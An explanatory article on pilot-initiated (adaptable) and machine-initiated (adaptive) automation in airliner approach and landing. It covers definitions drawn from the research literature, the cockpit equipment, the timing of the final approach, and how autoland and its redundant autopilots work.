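# Who starts the automation in approach and landing: pilot-initiated (adaptable) and machine-initiated (adaptive) systems

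## What are adaptable and adaptive automation, and how is an approach flown?

Adaptable and adaptive automation are two ways of passing work between a pilot and a machine during flight. In adaptable automation, the pilot starts the change, for example by pressing a button to engage the autopilot. In adaptive automation, the machine starts it, as a computer would if it engaged the autopilot because the pilot's heart rate and eye movements suggested overload. Pilots use adaptable automation on practically every airline flight, while adaptive automation is found mostly in laboratories and military research programmes. The choice between them matters most in approach and landing, when the aircraft has the least height and time to spare.

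Adaptable and adaptive automation both involve a division of tasks between pilot and machine, called the function allocation, which changes several times in an ordinary flight. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) traces lateral navigation (steering along the route) and vertical navigation (following the planned climb and descent) through a flight. Pilots usually do both during takeoff. They may hand over the vertical function in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take either one back during the descent. If a designer had to assign each function permanently, there would be only four possible designs, none of them practical. Tasks therefore have to move between pilot and machine in flight, which is called reallocation, and either the pilot or the machine has to decide when.

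### Three definitions

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), sorts automation into three kinds by how it is activated.

Static automation divides tasks the same way throughout the operation. The pilot can switch it on and off, but it does not respond to changes in the pilot's workload or performance. Adaptable automation lets the pilot raise or lower the amount of automation in flight to suit the weather, the phase of flight or the workload. Adaptive automation makes that adjustment without the pilot's intervention, in response to a trigger. The trigger may be a physiological signal from the pilot or a fact about the flight, such as its phase or how well someone is performing a task.

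The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines adaptable automation as automation that a human can activate, or whose level a human can modify, while the system is running. In adaptive automation, the system makes such changes itself, prompted by the clock, by how the person is doing, or by another criterion that the designers set in advance. This definition is broad enough to include a function that comes on at a preset moment, even if no sensor monitors the pilot. Vogl and colleagues class the plain autopilot as static, but the Academies' wording would make it adaptable. Under both sets of definitions, the system starts the reallocation in adaptive automation and the pilot starts it in adaptable automation.

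Inagaki describes a crew flying north who have already loaded the data for an automatic landing on Runway 01. The controller then reports a very strong south wind and assigns Runway 19, the opposite end of the same strip, which lacks the equipment for automatic landing. The pilots disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand over mountains, with little time. The allocation is dynamic because a large task moves from the autopilot to the pilots during the flight. Inagaki does not call it adaptive, because adaptive allocation uses criteria set in advance to decide when a task should move for the sake of safety, performance or workload.

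### Where the terms came from

The machine-initiated kind was named first. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed the things people do better than machines and vice versa, and designers used the list to assign each task permanently to one or the other. Raja Parasuraman, writing in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, traces the alternative to fixed assignment back to the computer pioneer J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The practical proposal came in 1974 from a University of Illinois project, sponsored by the US Air Force, to apply artificial intelligence to the cockpit. Inagaki recounts that the investigators first wanted only to get the technology to work, but then found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable courses of action that conflicted. The Fitts list didn't help, because either could do many of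 the tasks acceptably. William Rouse, one of the investigators, concluded that such tasks need not be assigned permanently, and called the resulting scheme adaptive aiding.

According to Rouse, pilots' comments on adaptive automation in 1974 and 1975 ranged from thoughtful cautions to "outright ridicule"; by 1987 they were positive but still conservative. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) quote him in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy that set out the case for adaptive automation in fighter aircraft. Pilots of automated aircraft were losing track of what their systems were doing, losing manual skill, and having trouble stepping in when something failed. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that these problems might arise because the automation was either wholly on or wholly off, and that automation that switched on and off with the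 demands on the pilot might avoid them. They acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this reliably in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

Even the most enthusiastic early designers of adaptive automation typically argued that the system should propose a change and the pilot should consent to it. The Pilot's Associate, a military programme to build a computer assistant for combat pilots, allowed its assistant to act without consent only when doing nothing would have immediate and dire consequences.

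"Adaptable" arrived from office and teaching software. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, call a program adaptable if the user can change its settings and adaptive if it changes them itself, on its own assumptions about what the user needs. They treat the two as ends of a scale with five positions:

1. The system makes the change and the user has no control over it.
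2. The system makes the change but informs the user beforehand.
3. The system suggests changes and the user selects among them.
4. The user asks for a change and the system carries it out.
5. The user makes the change with no prompting from the system.

Writers on aviation took some time to distinguish "adaptive" from "adaptable." Prinzel (2003), in the NASA memorandum *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, still described adaptive automation as a scheme in which pilot and system share control over changes. Prinzel and Kaber (2006), in *Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design*, reviewed the two under separate names. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* explains that some authors now avoid the word "adaptive" when the automated component does not itself trigger the shift of authority.

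### What each kind promises, and what it costs

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) compare ideal adaptive automation to a good human assistant, who provides what is needed "without being asked". They add that most adaptive systems have remained experimental because it is hard for a computer to perceive and interpret a situation correctly. The best argument for attempting them anyway is Rouse's, reported by Inagaki, that people need an aid most when they have the least attention left to operate it. Anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the aid could probably have done the task with little help. On this view, the aid will often have to start the change because the overloaded person cannot.

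The strength of this argument depends on how much work the request takes. Pressing one button takes very little compared with typing a new route into a computer during a busy descent, but the pilot must still notice that help would be welcome, which overloaded people don't always do well. Vogl and colleagues also describe systems that would give work back to the pilot when workload is low, to keep the pilot engaged.

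A change that the machine starts can surprise the pilot, who may not know that it has happened, or why, and may act against it. Inagaki adds that because computers fail and receive bad data, a pilot who knows that the machine can take over a task on its own authority may have to monitor it. That adds to the pilot's workload, which the automation was meant to reduce.

Automation can also start at the right moment but take over the wrong task. Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, had 60 students operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The students steered it along a route while watching a video feed for enemies and a map for changes, so most of the work was visual. One group had a sound that marked each change on the map, and the other had automatic driving. When the aid switched on and off with the difficulty of the task, workload fell in the group with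 the sound and rose in the group with automatic driving. The finding plausibly applies to airline pilots, although the study tested students at a desk. Automating the steering may do little for a pilot who is struggling with the radio. Broader evidence is more favorable to adaptive automation. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies of industrial work from 2000 to 2025 and found that it reliably lowered workload, with moderate gains in performance.

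Adaptable automation gives the pilot control and reduces that surprise, because the change follows from the pilot's own action. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) compare it to delegating work to a human subordinate, and list among its benefits a better grasp of the situation, a more even workload and greater acceptance. But choosing is itself a task, and Vogl and colleagues observe that the added steps can intrude on pilots who are already overtaxed, which mirrors Rouse's argument. Some surprise also remains, because a pilot who presses a button knows that something has changed but may still misjudge what the system will do next.

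### The equipment

Eric Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, describes the five pieces of equipment that matter here as they are on a Boeing 747-400. Other manufacturers use other names for much the same equipment.

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed or a power setting. Their targets can come from the flight management system or the mode control panel. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route as a series of waypoints, some with altitude or speed limits, and calculates an efficient path through them. Pilots program it on a small screen and keyboard. The mode control panel is a strip of knobs and buttons on which pilots dial in a heading, speed or altitude and select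 what the autopilot should do with it. Pilots must use this panel to enter every altitude that air traffic control assigns, even when the flight management system is guiding the descent, and the automation will not take the aircraft below that altitude.

The fifth is the mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main flight display. A mode is a way of controlling the aircraft, defined by which target to follow and whether to follow it with pitch (the angle of the nose) or thrust. A modern system may have hundreds of modes, some only subtly different. On the 747-400, the vertical navigation button can produce at least three behaviours in a descent. Depending on where the aircraft is relative to its plan, the automation may adjust pitch to follow the planned path, hold a speed, or level off at the altitude set on the panel. The button looks the same in each case, so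 pilots have to read the annunciator to know which behaviour is active.

### From cruise to the runway

*Descent.* The flight management system calculates a top of descent, the point from which the aircraft can come down with the engines near idle and arrive at the right height and speed. The controller clears the flight to descend, the crew sets the new altitude, and the aircraft starts down, often along a published arrival route. Much of the work from here on is managing energy, because a jet at idle thrust loses excess height and speed slowly. If an unexpected tailwind carries the aircraft above its planned path, the automation lowers the nose to get back, and the speed rises. Johnson reports that at 10 knots over the planned speed, the message "DRAG REQUIRED" appears and the pilots extend the speed brakes, panels on the wings that disrupt the airflow. During the descent, the pilots also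 brief the approach, run the checklists and talk to air traffic control.

*Interception.* Most large airports have an instrument landing system, which sends two radio beams up the approach path from transmitters by the runway. One beam, the localiser, gives left-and-right guidance, and the other, the glideslope, gives up-and-down guidance along a slope of about three degrees. The controller usually steers the aircraft to meet the localiser at a shallow angle and the glideslope from below. The crew arms the approach mode, which sets the autopilot to follow each beam once the aircraft reaches it. The autopilot then turns onto the localiser and starts down the glideslope, typically at 2,000 to 3,000 feet above the ground and six to nine nautical miles from the runway. The pilots lower the landing gear and extend the flaps in stages; the flaps allow the wings to support the aircraft at landing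 speed.

At a set height, commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, the crew makes a *stabilised-approach check*. They check that the aircraft is on the path and near its target speed, with gear and flaps set for landing, suitable thrust and a moderate rate of descent. If it is not, airline procedures call for a go-around, in which the crew abandons the approach and climbs away.

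The *decision height* on a basic instrument approach is usually 200 feet. At that height the pilot must have the runway or its lights in view, or go around. In worse weather, suitably equipped aircraft and runways allow lower decision heights, or none, with the autopilot making the landing (autoland).

*Flare, touchdown and rollout.* At about 30 feet the pilot, or the autopilot in an autoland, raises the nose to slow the descent, and thrust drops to idle. The main wheels touch first, then the nose wheel. Panels on top of the wings rise to shift the aircraft's weight onto the wheels. Reverse thrust and brakes slow the aircraft while the pilot or autopilot keeps it on the runway centreline.

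*Go-around.* The crew can break off the approach at any point before touchdown, and even briefly after it, though normally not once they have selected reverse thrust. The aircraft needs go-around thrust and a raised nose almost at once. The flaps then come up a stage, the landing gear retracts when the aircraft is definitely climbing, and the aircraft follows a published route back to a safe altitude. The crew switches abruptly from slowing down and descending to accelerating and climbing, with half a dozen settings to change in under a minute.

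### How much time there is

An aircraft on a three-degree slope descends about 318 feet per nautical mile. An airliner with a ground speed of 132 knots covers 2.2 nautical miles a minute, so it descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, or 11.7 feet a second. Dividing its height by that rate gives the time left before touchdown.

| Height above the runway | Time left at 700 feet a minute | Distance left along the ground |
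|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 86 seconds | 3.1 nautical miles |
| 500 feet | 43 seconds | 1.6 nautical miles |
| 200 feet | 17 seconds | 0.6 nautical miles |
| 100 feet | 8.6 seconds | 0.3 nautical miles |

The flare adds a few seconds to the last time. A tailwind, a heavier aircraft that lands faster, or a descent that is already too steep shortens all of these times.

For comparison, airliners carry a system that warns of a collision with other traffic and tells the crew to climb or descend. According to Inagaki, pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and that is a practised response to a spoken command. An aircraft on the glideslope descends 58 feet in five seconds. This hardly matters at 1,000 feet, but an aircraft that starts at 100 feet is left at 42 feet, with the flare about a second away. A pilot who has to recognise trouble and then call for help from the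 automation uses up those seconds before any help comes, and a pilot whose aircraft has just done something unasked may need the same seconds to work out what it is doing.

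## How can one tell which kind a system is?

It is not always obvious whether an aircraft has done something unasked. Suppose a pilot presses the approach button, and three minutes later the aircraft turns towards the runway without anyone touching the controls. The autopilot began the turn, but only because the pilot had told it to do so on reaching the localiser. "Who started it?" has two reasonable answers here, because starting a change involves noticing that it is needed and deciding to make it, and pilot and machine can divide those steps between them. Six questions keep the steps apart:

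1. Does a task pass between pilot and machine, or does only the mode change?
2. Who detects the need for the change?
3. Who decides to make it?
4. Did the pilot consent in advance, by arming the function?
5. Can the pilot refuse the change, or override it afterwards?
6. Does the task pass to the machine or back to the pilot?

*Task or mode.* When an autopilot switches from holding a heading to following the localiser, it is steering both before and after the switch. The mode annunciator changes, and the pilot needs to notice, but no task has moved between pilot and machine. That conclusion depends a little on how finely one divides the work. Feigh and colleagues report Miller and Parasuraman's argument that people carry out tasks as sequences of smaller ones, each of which a designer can automate separately. Choosing when to turn is one of these smaller tasks, and the machine performs it.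 But the pilot handed it over by pressing the button, so the pilot started that reallocation.

Here, a machine "decides" if its program starts the change without waiting for a person. Feigh and colleagues take two terms from a 1985 report by Barnes and Grossman on electronic warfare. Under executive logic, the system makes a change only after a human approves it, while under emergency logic it acts on its own assessment of the situation, without consent. Feigh and colleagues add that adaptive systems that shift authority are rare in any field.

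*Arming and overriding.* Arming is consent, given in advance, for a particular function to act under a particular condition. An override works after the function has started, and a pilot can have either without the other. *Guidelines for mitigating pilot errors in use of flight deck automation* (Rogers, 2011) repeats advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration that users should always be able to override automation unless they have too little time to decide. That exception is a large one near the ground. *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (Cahill, Callari and colleagues, 2018) proposes a cockpit assistant that monitors the crew's workload and shifts tasks to the automation when the workload gets too high. The crew can overrule the assistant except in critical situations, such as incapacitation.

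An autopilot starts a reallocation of work whether it takes over or disconnects itself, but disconnecting leaves the pilot with more to do. According to Feigh and colleagues, earlier writers focused more on what switches automation on than on what switches it off, although unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents.

### Three hard cases

Armed functions, protections that nobody selects, and systems that act unless the pilot refuses are all difficult to classify. The table includes two armed functions, the approach mode and the autobrake, because they fall into different classes. The pilot sets the autobrake before landing, and it applies the wheel brakes after touchdown.

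| | Approach mode, with the autopilot already on | Autobrake | Protection that is always on | System that acts unless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a task pass? | No, only the mode changes | Yes, braking | Disputed | Yes |
| Who detects the need? | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Who decides? | Pilot, in advance | Pilot, in advance | Machine, by a rule the designer fixed | Machine, subject to a veto |
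| Did the pilot arm it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can the pilot refuse or override? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes, while time allows |
| Which way does the task pass? | Neither | To the machine | To the machine, if at all | Either |

The machine detects the condition in all four cases, so a definition based only on detection would classify them all as adaptive. The National Academies' definition is close to this, since it covers any system that changes its own level of automation in response to a predefined characteristic, such as touchdown. If the test is who made the decision, the autobrake is adaptable, because the pilot chose the function and the setting and knows when it will act.

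However, a pilot who armed a function ten minutes ago may have forgotten it, or the controller may have changed the runway since. When the function engages, it can then surprise the pilot as much as a change that nobody requested. Arming therefore shows who decided to use the function, but does not guarantee that the pilot is ready when it engages.

The always-on protection, such as a function that keeps the aircraft from stalling whatever the pilot does with the controls, is harder to classify. It can be seen as static, because the designer gave the machine the job of preventing stalls for the whole flight, so no task passes to the machine when the function acts. It can also be seen as adaptive, because control of the aircraft's pitch passes from the pilot to the machine for a few seconds, and the machine initiates the transfer without being armed. The second reading suits approach and landing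 better, because a pilot at 100 feet needs to know who controls the nose at that moment, and the designer's permanent division of duties is of little help.

Protections also differ in what triggers them. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a 2020 report by O'Hara and Higgins for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that in 2012 Inagaki and Sheridan distinguished between a machine stepping in because the operator has failed to do something necessary and a machine stepping in because the operator is doing something inappropriate. They suggested that operators can accept the first kind of takeover but may resist the second, which stops them from doing what they want. A function that adds thrust when the pilot has let the speed decay is of the first kind, and one that limits how far the pilot can raise the nose is of the second.

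Under management by exception, a system acts unless the operator refuses, while under management by permission it waits for the operator's approval. O'Hara and Higgins give an example of permission from the NuScale nuclear plant, as its designers described it in 2016. The automation monitors the concentration of boron, which helps control the reaction, in the reactor's cooling water. If the concentration needs correcting, the automation recommends an action, and the operator accepts, modifies or rejects it.

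A correction that needs the operator's approval waits if the operator is busy, whereas under management by exception it goes ahead unless the operator refuses. The two arrangements could use identical screens and would differ only when nobody answered. A pilot who does not answer may agree, may be busy or may be unconscious, so silence is poor evidence of consent. It is therefore fairer to say that under management by exception the machine decides and the pilot has a veto. The veto is less useful near the ground, because an aircraft on the glideslope descends 58 feet during a five-second window for refusal.

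Published descriptions do not always show which kind a system is. Cahill and colleagues write that crews can override the "proposals/decisions" of the assistant they describe, which leaves open whether it waits for the crew's answer before acting. They also call the arrangement a partnership and contrast it with schemes in which the system can manage changes of control on its own.

### Is an ordinary autopilot static or adaptable?

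Vogl and colleagues class both the autopilot and the flight management system as static because the level of automation stays the same until the pilot intervenes. Cahill and colleagues describe today's cockpit automation as based on static task assignments, with no adaptive capabilities. Yet they also cite Kaber and Prinzel's definition, under which a system is adaptable if a human must delegate tasks and authority to it during operation, as a pilot does when engaging an autopilot.

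O'Hara and Higgins take a third position, using "adaptive" for both kinds and treating a command from the operator as one trigger among several. They say this usage is consistent with most of the literature. But they exclude a simple choice between manual and automatic control, on the ground that an operator's state, such as workload, does not typically prompt that choice.

This exclusion is difficult to apply. O'Hara and Higgins classify a General Electric reactor control system with three settings as adaptive. Operators do everything themselves in the first setting, receive advice in the second, and leave the control actions to the system in the third. An operator might choose any of these settings for the same reason that a pilot engages an autopilot, so it is unclear why having three settings rather than two should make a system adaptive.

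Much of the disagreement arises because some writers classify a single device and others the whole cockpit. Suppose a pilot engages the autopilot to hold a heading, switches on the autothrottle, and then has the autopilot follow the route in the flight management system. Each device offers little more than on and off, so "static" describes it reasonably well. But the pilot has raised the level of automation in the cockpit three times, which makes the cockpit adaptable. The cockpit is the more useful unit for approach and landing, because the pilot's work depends on everything that is switched on. By the six questions, engaging the autopilot is an adaptable change, since a task passes from the pilot to the automation and the pilot sees the need for the change and decides to make it.

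Other writers use "adaptive" and "adaptable" more broadly. Feigh and colleagues recognise four kinds of adaptation: a system may change who does a task, when it is done, how the system interacts with the user, or what information it presents. Modern airliners suppress minor warnings during takeoff and landing to avoid interrupting the pilots, and Feigh and colleagues count this as a change in when a task is done. By that definition, modern airliners use adaptive automation on every flight, although no flying task passes between pilot and machine. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses "adaptable" for an arrangement in which people choose how much information an automated adviser shows them, which also leaves the division of tasks unchanged.

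*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* draws a different distinction, between automation, which may carry out predetermined functions, and autonomy, which selects among courses of action under uncertainty. On this view, a protection with a fixed speed limit would be automation, however abruptly it acted.

The number of systems that count as adaptive depends on the definition. O'Hara and Higgins report that the nuclear industry has developed several adaptive systems, all of them "operator commanded". By Vogl and colleagues' definitions, those systems are adaptable, and the industry has almost no adaptive ones. The General Electric system is a partial exception because it starts one reallocation itself, returning to manual operation after an abnormal event such as an emergency reactor shutdown.

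The definition also affects what an experiment can show. O'Hara and Higgins review a 2010 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which students controlled three simulated drones and performed better when they could choose among more levels of automation. Shaw and colleagues took the result as support for adaptive automation, but the students made every change themselves, so the study provides no evidence about machine-initiated changes. O'Hara and Higgins add that because the comparison was with fully manual control, the gain may have come simply from having automation.

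### Adaptive control is something else

Engineers use the similar term *adaptive control* for a controller that retunes itself to keep the aircraft responding the same way as conditions change. This retuning does not move work between pilot and machine.

A simple pitch controller measures the error *e*, the difference between the pitch the aircraft should have and the pitch it has. It then moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, by an angle

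δ = *K* × *e*

where *K*, the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts. The force from a given elevator angle grows with the square of the airspeed. At twice the speed, the same angle produces four times the force, so *K* should fall to about a quarter of its former value to produce the same force for the same error. If *K* stayed at its low-speed value, the controller would overcorrect.

The simplest solution is gain scheduling, which stores a table of gains for different speeds. In adaptive control proper, the controller calculates new gains in flight from how the aircraft responds. Either way, the adjustment doesn't change whether the autopilot is controlling pitch or the pilot is flying by hand with the controller's help.

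The distinction between adaptive automation and gain scheduling is not always clear. Feigh and colleagues use car steering whose sensitivity changes with speed to illustrate what an adaptive system might do. The driver steers throughout, so no task is reallocated, and the example is closer to gain scheduling than to adaptive automation.

### Do pilots notice the difference?

*Human Performance Risks and Benefits of Adaptive Systems on the Flight Deck* (Dorneich, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) examines how such systems look to pilots. It first describes the types and characteristics of an adaptive system's components in a framework, then uses that framework to analyse the risks and benefits, treating the condition that triggers a change separately from the change itself.

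The risk from a trigger depended mainly on its complexity and its transparency (how easily a pilot can see what sets it off). The risk from the change itself depended mainly on the level of the task and on whether the system altered the control of the aircraft or only the information displayed. A system that rearranges a screen and one that moves the elevator therefore need to be assessed separately, even if the same trigger starts both.

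Dorneich and colleagues then prepared eight storyboards, each representing an adaptive system, and had pilots evaluate them to explore the issues in more detail and look for ways to reduce the risks. The pilots did not seem to distinguish adaptive automation from normal automation if its rules were "simple and obvious". They saw more risk when the triggers were so complex and opaque that the system appeared non-deterministic, as though the same situation might produce different results. A computer that follows fixed rules can easily give this impression to someone who cannot see the rules.

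Storyboards are useful for drawing out opinions, but they cannot show how a pilot would react to an unexpected change at 200 feet. The finding is about perceived risk. A pilot might rate a simple system as ordinary after seeing it in a storyboard and still be startled by it in flight.

If pilots regard a simple machine-initiated function as ordinary automation, they may report that they fly nothing adaptive while relying on several such functions, which makes their reports weaker evidence that adaptive systems are rare. Any count of adaptive systems therefore has to be based on how each system works. Airliners may lack only a narrower class of adaptive system, with triggers that are hard to see and predict, such as an estimate of workload from the pilot's heart rate and eye movements.

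However predictable a system is, it still matters whether the pilot has to request the change. An adaptable system with clear rules does nothing for a pilot who has not noticed the problem or cannot reach the button. Predictability matters too, and a pilot-initiated system can be the harder one to predict. The pilot presses the vertical navigation button on the 747-400, but it can lead to at least three behaviours in a descent, while a protection that acts automatically at one fixed speed has a single rule to learn.

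## Who starts each function in an ordinary airliner approach?

On an ordinary approach, the pilots choose every function the aircraft uses, but the automation often determines when each one starts. The table covers a modern airliner from the top of descent to taxi speed. Details vary by aircraft type, and some differ between Boeing and Airbus.

| Function | Who selects or arms it | What makes it engage | How the pilot cancels it |
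|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral navigation | Pilot, with a button or knob | The pilot's selection, if the aircraft is on or near the route | Select a heading, or disconnect the autopilot |
| Vertical navigation | Pilot, with a button or knob | Boeing: reaching the top of descent with a lower altitude set. Airbus: the pilot's push on the altitude knob | Select another vertical mode, or disconnect the autopilot |
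| Altitude target | Pilot, by dialling it in | Nearing that altitude, where the autopilot levels off | Dial in another altitude, or disconnect the autopilot |
| Speed | Pilot engages the autothrottle; the target comes from the pilot or the flight management system | The pilot's selection | Press the autothrottle disconnect switch |
| Approach mode | Pilot arms it | Reaching each radio beam | Press the button again or select another mode; near the ground, disconnect the autopilot or go around |
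| Flaps | Pilot | Moving the flap lever | Move the lever back |
| Landing gear | Pilot | Moving the gear lever | Move the lever back |
| Speed brakes | Pilot | Moving the speed brake lever | Stow the lever |
| Autoland | Pilot, by arming the approach mode and keeping the autopilot on | Descending through set heights | Disconnect the autopilot, or go around |
| Ground spoilers | Pilot arms them with the speed brake lever | Wheels on the runway and thrust at idle | Stow the lever, or advance the thrust levers to go around |
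| Autobrake | Pilot chooses a setting | Touchdown, or on an Airbus the extension of the ground spoilers | Press the brake pedals, or switch it off |
| Reverse thrust | Pilot | Pulling the reverse levers, once the aircraft senses the ground | Return the levers |

The pilot directly operates the flaps, gear, speed brakes and reverse thrust. Levelling off, following the beams, landing automatically, raising the ground spoilers and braking each start when a condition that the pilot accepted beforehand is met. If we classify the functions by who made the decision, none of the twelve is adaptive. The table omits protections and automatic disconnections, which no pilot selects.

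### The descent

At the start of the descent, arming a change and commanding it can differ by a single action on the altitude knob. On a Boeing with vertical navigation engaged, the crew can set a lower altitude early and the aircraft will start down by itself at the top of descent. An Airbus stays level until the pilot pushes or pulls the altitude knob. A distracted Airbus crew can therefore fly past the top of descent and end up too high, while a distracted Boeing crew may be surprised when the aircraft descends. Neither aircraft starts down if the pilot never sets a lower altitude. In the 747-400 that Johnson describes, the message "RESET MCP ALTITUDE" appears 10 nautical miles before the top of descent, but the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude until somebody turns the knob.

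Speed is harder to follow, because the autopilot controls it in some phases and the autothrottle in others. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), part of a training kit on approach and landing accidents, explains that when the engines are at idle, the autothrottle has nothing to adjust, so the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. On the glideslope, the autopilot uses the nose to stay on the beam, so the autothrottle holds the speed with thrust. Control of speed therefore passes from the autopilot to the autothrottle in the mode transition at glideslope capture. A pilot who wants to slow down needs to know which of the two is controlling the speed.

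Once the pilot selects vertical navigation, it also makes changes that the pilot may not have had in mind. According to Johnson, if a headwind pulls the speed 15 knots below plan, the automation adds thrust. If a tailwind carries the aircraft above the planned path and the speed brakes cannot bring it back, the automation keeps following the path until the error exceeds 400 feet. It then stops following the path and holds speed instead, so it no longer adjusts the descent to meet the altitude limits along the route. The pilot has to notice this and tell the controller.

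The Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to know at all times what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. Pilots tell the aircraft what to do by arming or selecting a mode, or by entering a target. The Foundation's task force found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20 percent of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. The crews were either unaware of the active mode or unfamiliar with the system. These figures are old and cover far more than unexpected mode changes, but they show that pilots can lose track of functions they started themselves.

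The briefing note's remedy is to step down to simpler automation. A pilot in doubt goes from the flight management system to targets on the mode control panel, and then to flying by hand. The note advises pilots not to reprogram the computer until the aircraft is back on its path, and to disconnect the autopilot rather than force the controls while it is on.

### Flaps, landing gear and speed brakes

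Johnson says that only the pilot can deploy the flaps, the gear and the speed brakes, because nobody has automated them. This is still true of the landing gear on airliners, but it needs some qualification for flaps and speed brakes.

Largely the same panels serve as speed brakes in flight and as ground spoilers after touchdown, when they extend automatically if the pilot has armed them. The Boeing 787 also has a function called autodrag, which raises some of the panels on the wings when the aircraft is above the glideslope with landing flaps set and the thrust levers at idle. This helps the aircraft descend to the glideslope without gaining speed. Flaps have had a limited automatic function for much longer. Many Boeing airliners, including the 747-400, partly retract the flaps if the aircraft flies too fast for the setting, and extend them again when it slows down. Both functions adjust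 a configuration that the pilot has chosen, and the pilot still decides when to select landing flaps.

So the statement holds for the main decision, when to configure the aircraft for landing. It also means that an airliner cannot complete a normal automatic landing by itself, because someone has to lower the landing gear and set the flaps on the way down.

### How an automatic landing works

The first automatic landing of a commercial flight with passengers took place at Paris-Orly on January 9, 1969, in a Sud Aviation Caravelle. In *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, a 2011 article in Airbus's safety magazine, Captain Norden adds that every Airbus type from the A300 to the A380 can land automatically. According to Airbus's *Autoland Tests* (2023), autoland can follow either an instrument landing system or a GLS, which sends corrected satellite positions from a ground station. Regulators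 have certified autoland on Airbus aircraft with all engines running and with one engine out.

An Airbus A320 landing goes roughly as follows. The mode names and heights come from FlyByWire, a project that documents the aircraft for flight simulator users.

1. *Preparation.* The crew checks that the runway, the wind and the aircraft's equipment are within the limits for autoland, and selects the landing system's frequency.
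2. *Arming.* With one autopilot on, the pilot presses the approach button and then engages the second autopilot.
3. *Capture.* The autopilot captures the localiser and then the glideslope, while the crew lowers the gear and extends the flaps.
4. *Land mode.* At 350 feet the annunciator changes to "LAND". From here on, the panel's other mode buttons no longer take the aircraft off the beams. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilots or go around.
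5. *Flare.* At 40 feet, as measured by a radio altimeter pointing at the ground, the autopilot begins to raise the nose. At 30 feet the thrust goes to idle.
6. *Rollout.* When the main wheels touch, the autopilot starts steering along the runway centreline, and it continues until the pilot disconnects it.

Other aircraft types differ in the details. On the Boeing 747-400, the approach button arms the second and third autopilots, which join the first at about 1,500 feet. In an Airbus A340 landing that Norden describes, two modes engaged at 30 feet. One reduced thrust, and the other, called ALIGN, lined the nose up with the runway. In a crosswind, an aircraft flies with its nose pointing somewhat into the wind and has to straighten up before the wheels touch.

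Between the pilot's last button press and taxi speed, the A320 changes mode six times: onto the localiser, onto the glideslope, into land mode, into the flare, to idle thrust and into the rollout. These changes follow in a fixed order from the crew's decision to arm the approach and keep the autopilots on, and the aircraft will not land itself unless the crew has done both. Someone watching only the annunciator could mistake the A320 for a highly autonomous machine.

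The system also arms some modes itself. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, which sets out how manufacturers can get landing systems approved in the United States, requires a continuous display of the modes in operation and those armed to engage later. It allows for both modes armed by the crew and modes the system arms itself, for example after a self-test before landing. The pilot of an autoland therefore consents to a whole sequence and has to read the display to see which stage it has reached.

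On the A320, a pilot also chooses an automatic landing partly by not disconnecting the autopilot. FlyByWire describes the procedure as almost identical to an ordinary instrument approach, except that the pilot engages the second autopilot instead of disconnecting the first. The system still lands the aircraft only after the pilot has engaged the autopilot and armed the approach, so it differs from a system that acts unless somebody refuses.

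### Why there are two or three autopilots

At 50 feet, a faulty autopilot can fly an aircraft into the ground within seconds. Autoland therefore has to detect its own errors, usually by having several channels calculate the same command and comparing the results.

If a system has two channels and they disagree, there is no way to tell from the comparison which one is wrong. The safe response is to disconnect both and leave the aircraft flying steadily, with its controls in balance, so that the pilot can take over. A system that does this is *fail-passive*. The FAA's airworthiness circular requires that a fault in such a system cause no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude after the disconnection. The pilot then has to land by hand or go around, and must have seen enough of the runway to choose. Fail-passive landings therefore have a decision height, typically 50 feet, which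 the aircraft reaches about four seconds before the runway on a normal descent.

A *fail-operational* system can lose any one component and still finish the landing. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) lists several arrangements. One uses three autopilots, so that the two that agree can outvote the third and continue to check each other. Another uses two autopilots with two channels each. If the channels in one autopilot disagree, that autopilot drops out and the other lands the aircraft. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2022), requires the system to continue as a fail-passive one after the first fault.

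A simple calculation shows why the second autopilot helps so much. Assume, purely for illustration, that an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours. The last 200 feet take 17 seconds, or 0.0047 hours, so the chance of a failure in that time is

0.0047 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000047

or about 1 in 210,000. If two autopilots fail independently, the chance of losing both is the square of that number, about 1 in 45 billion. The weak point is the word "independently". Two autopilots that share a power supply or a faulty sensor can fail together, and the square then means nothing. EASA accordingly asks for special precautions against the redundant parts disengaging at the same time.

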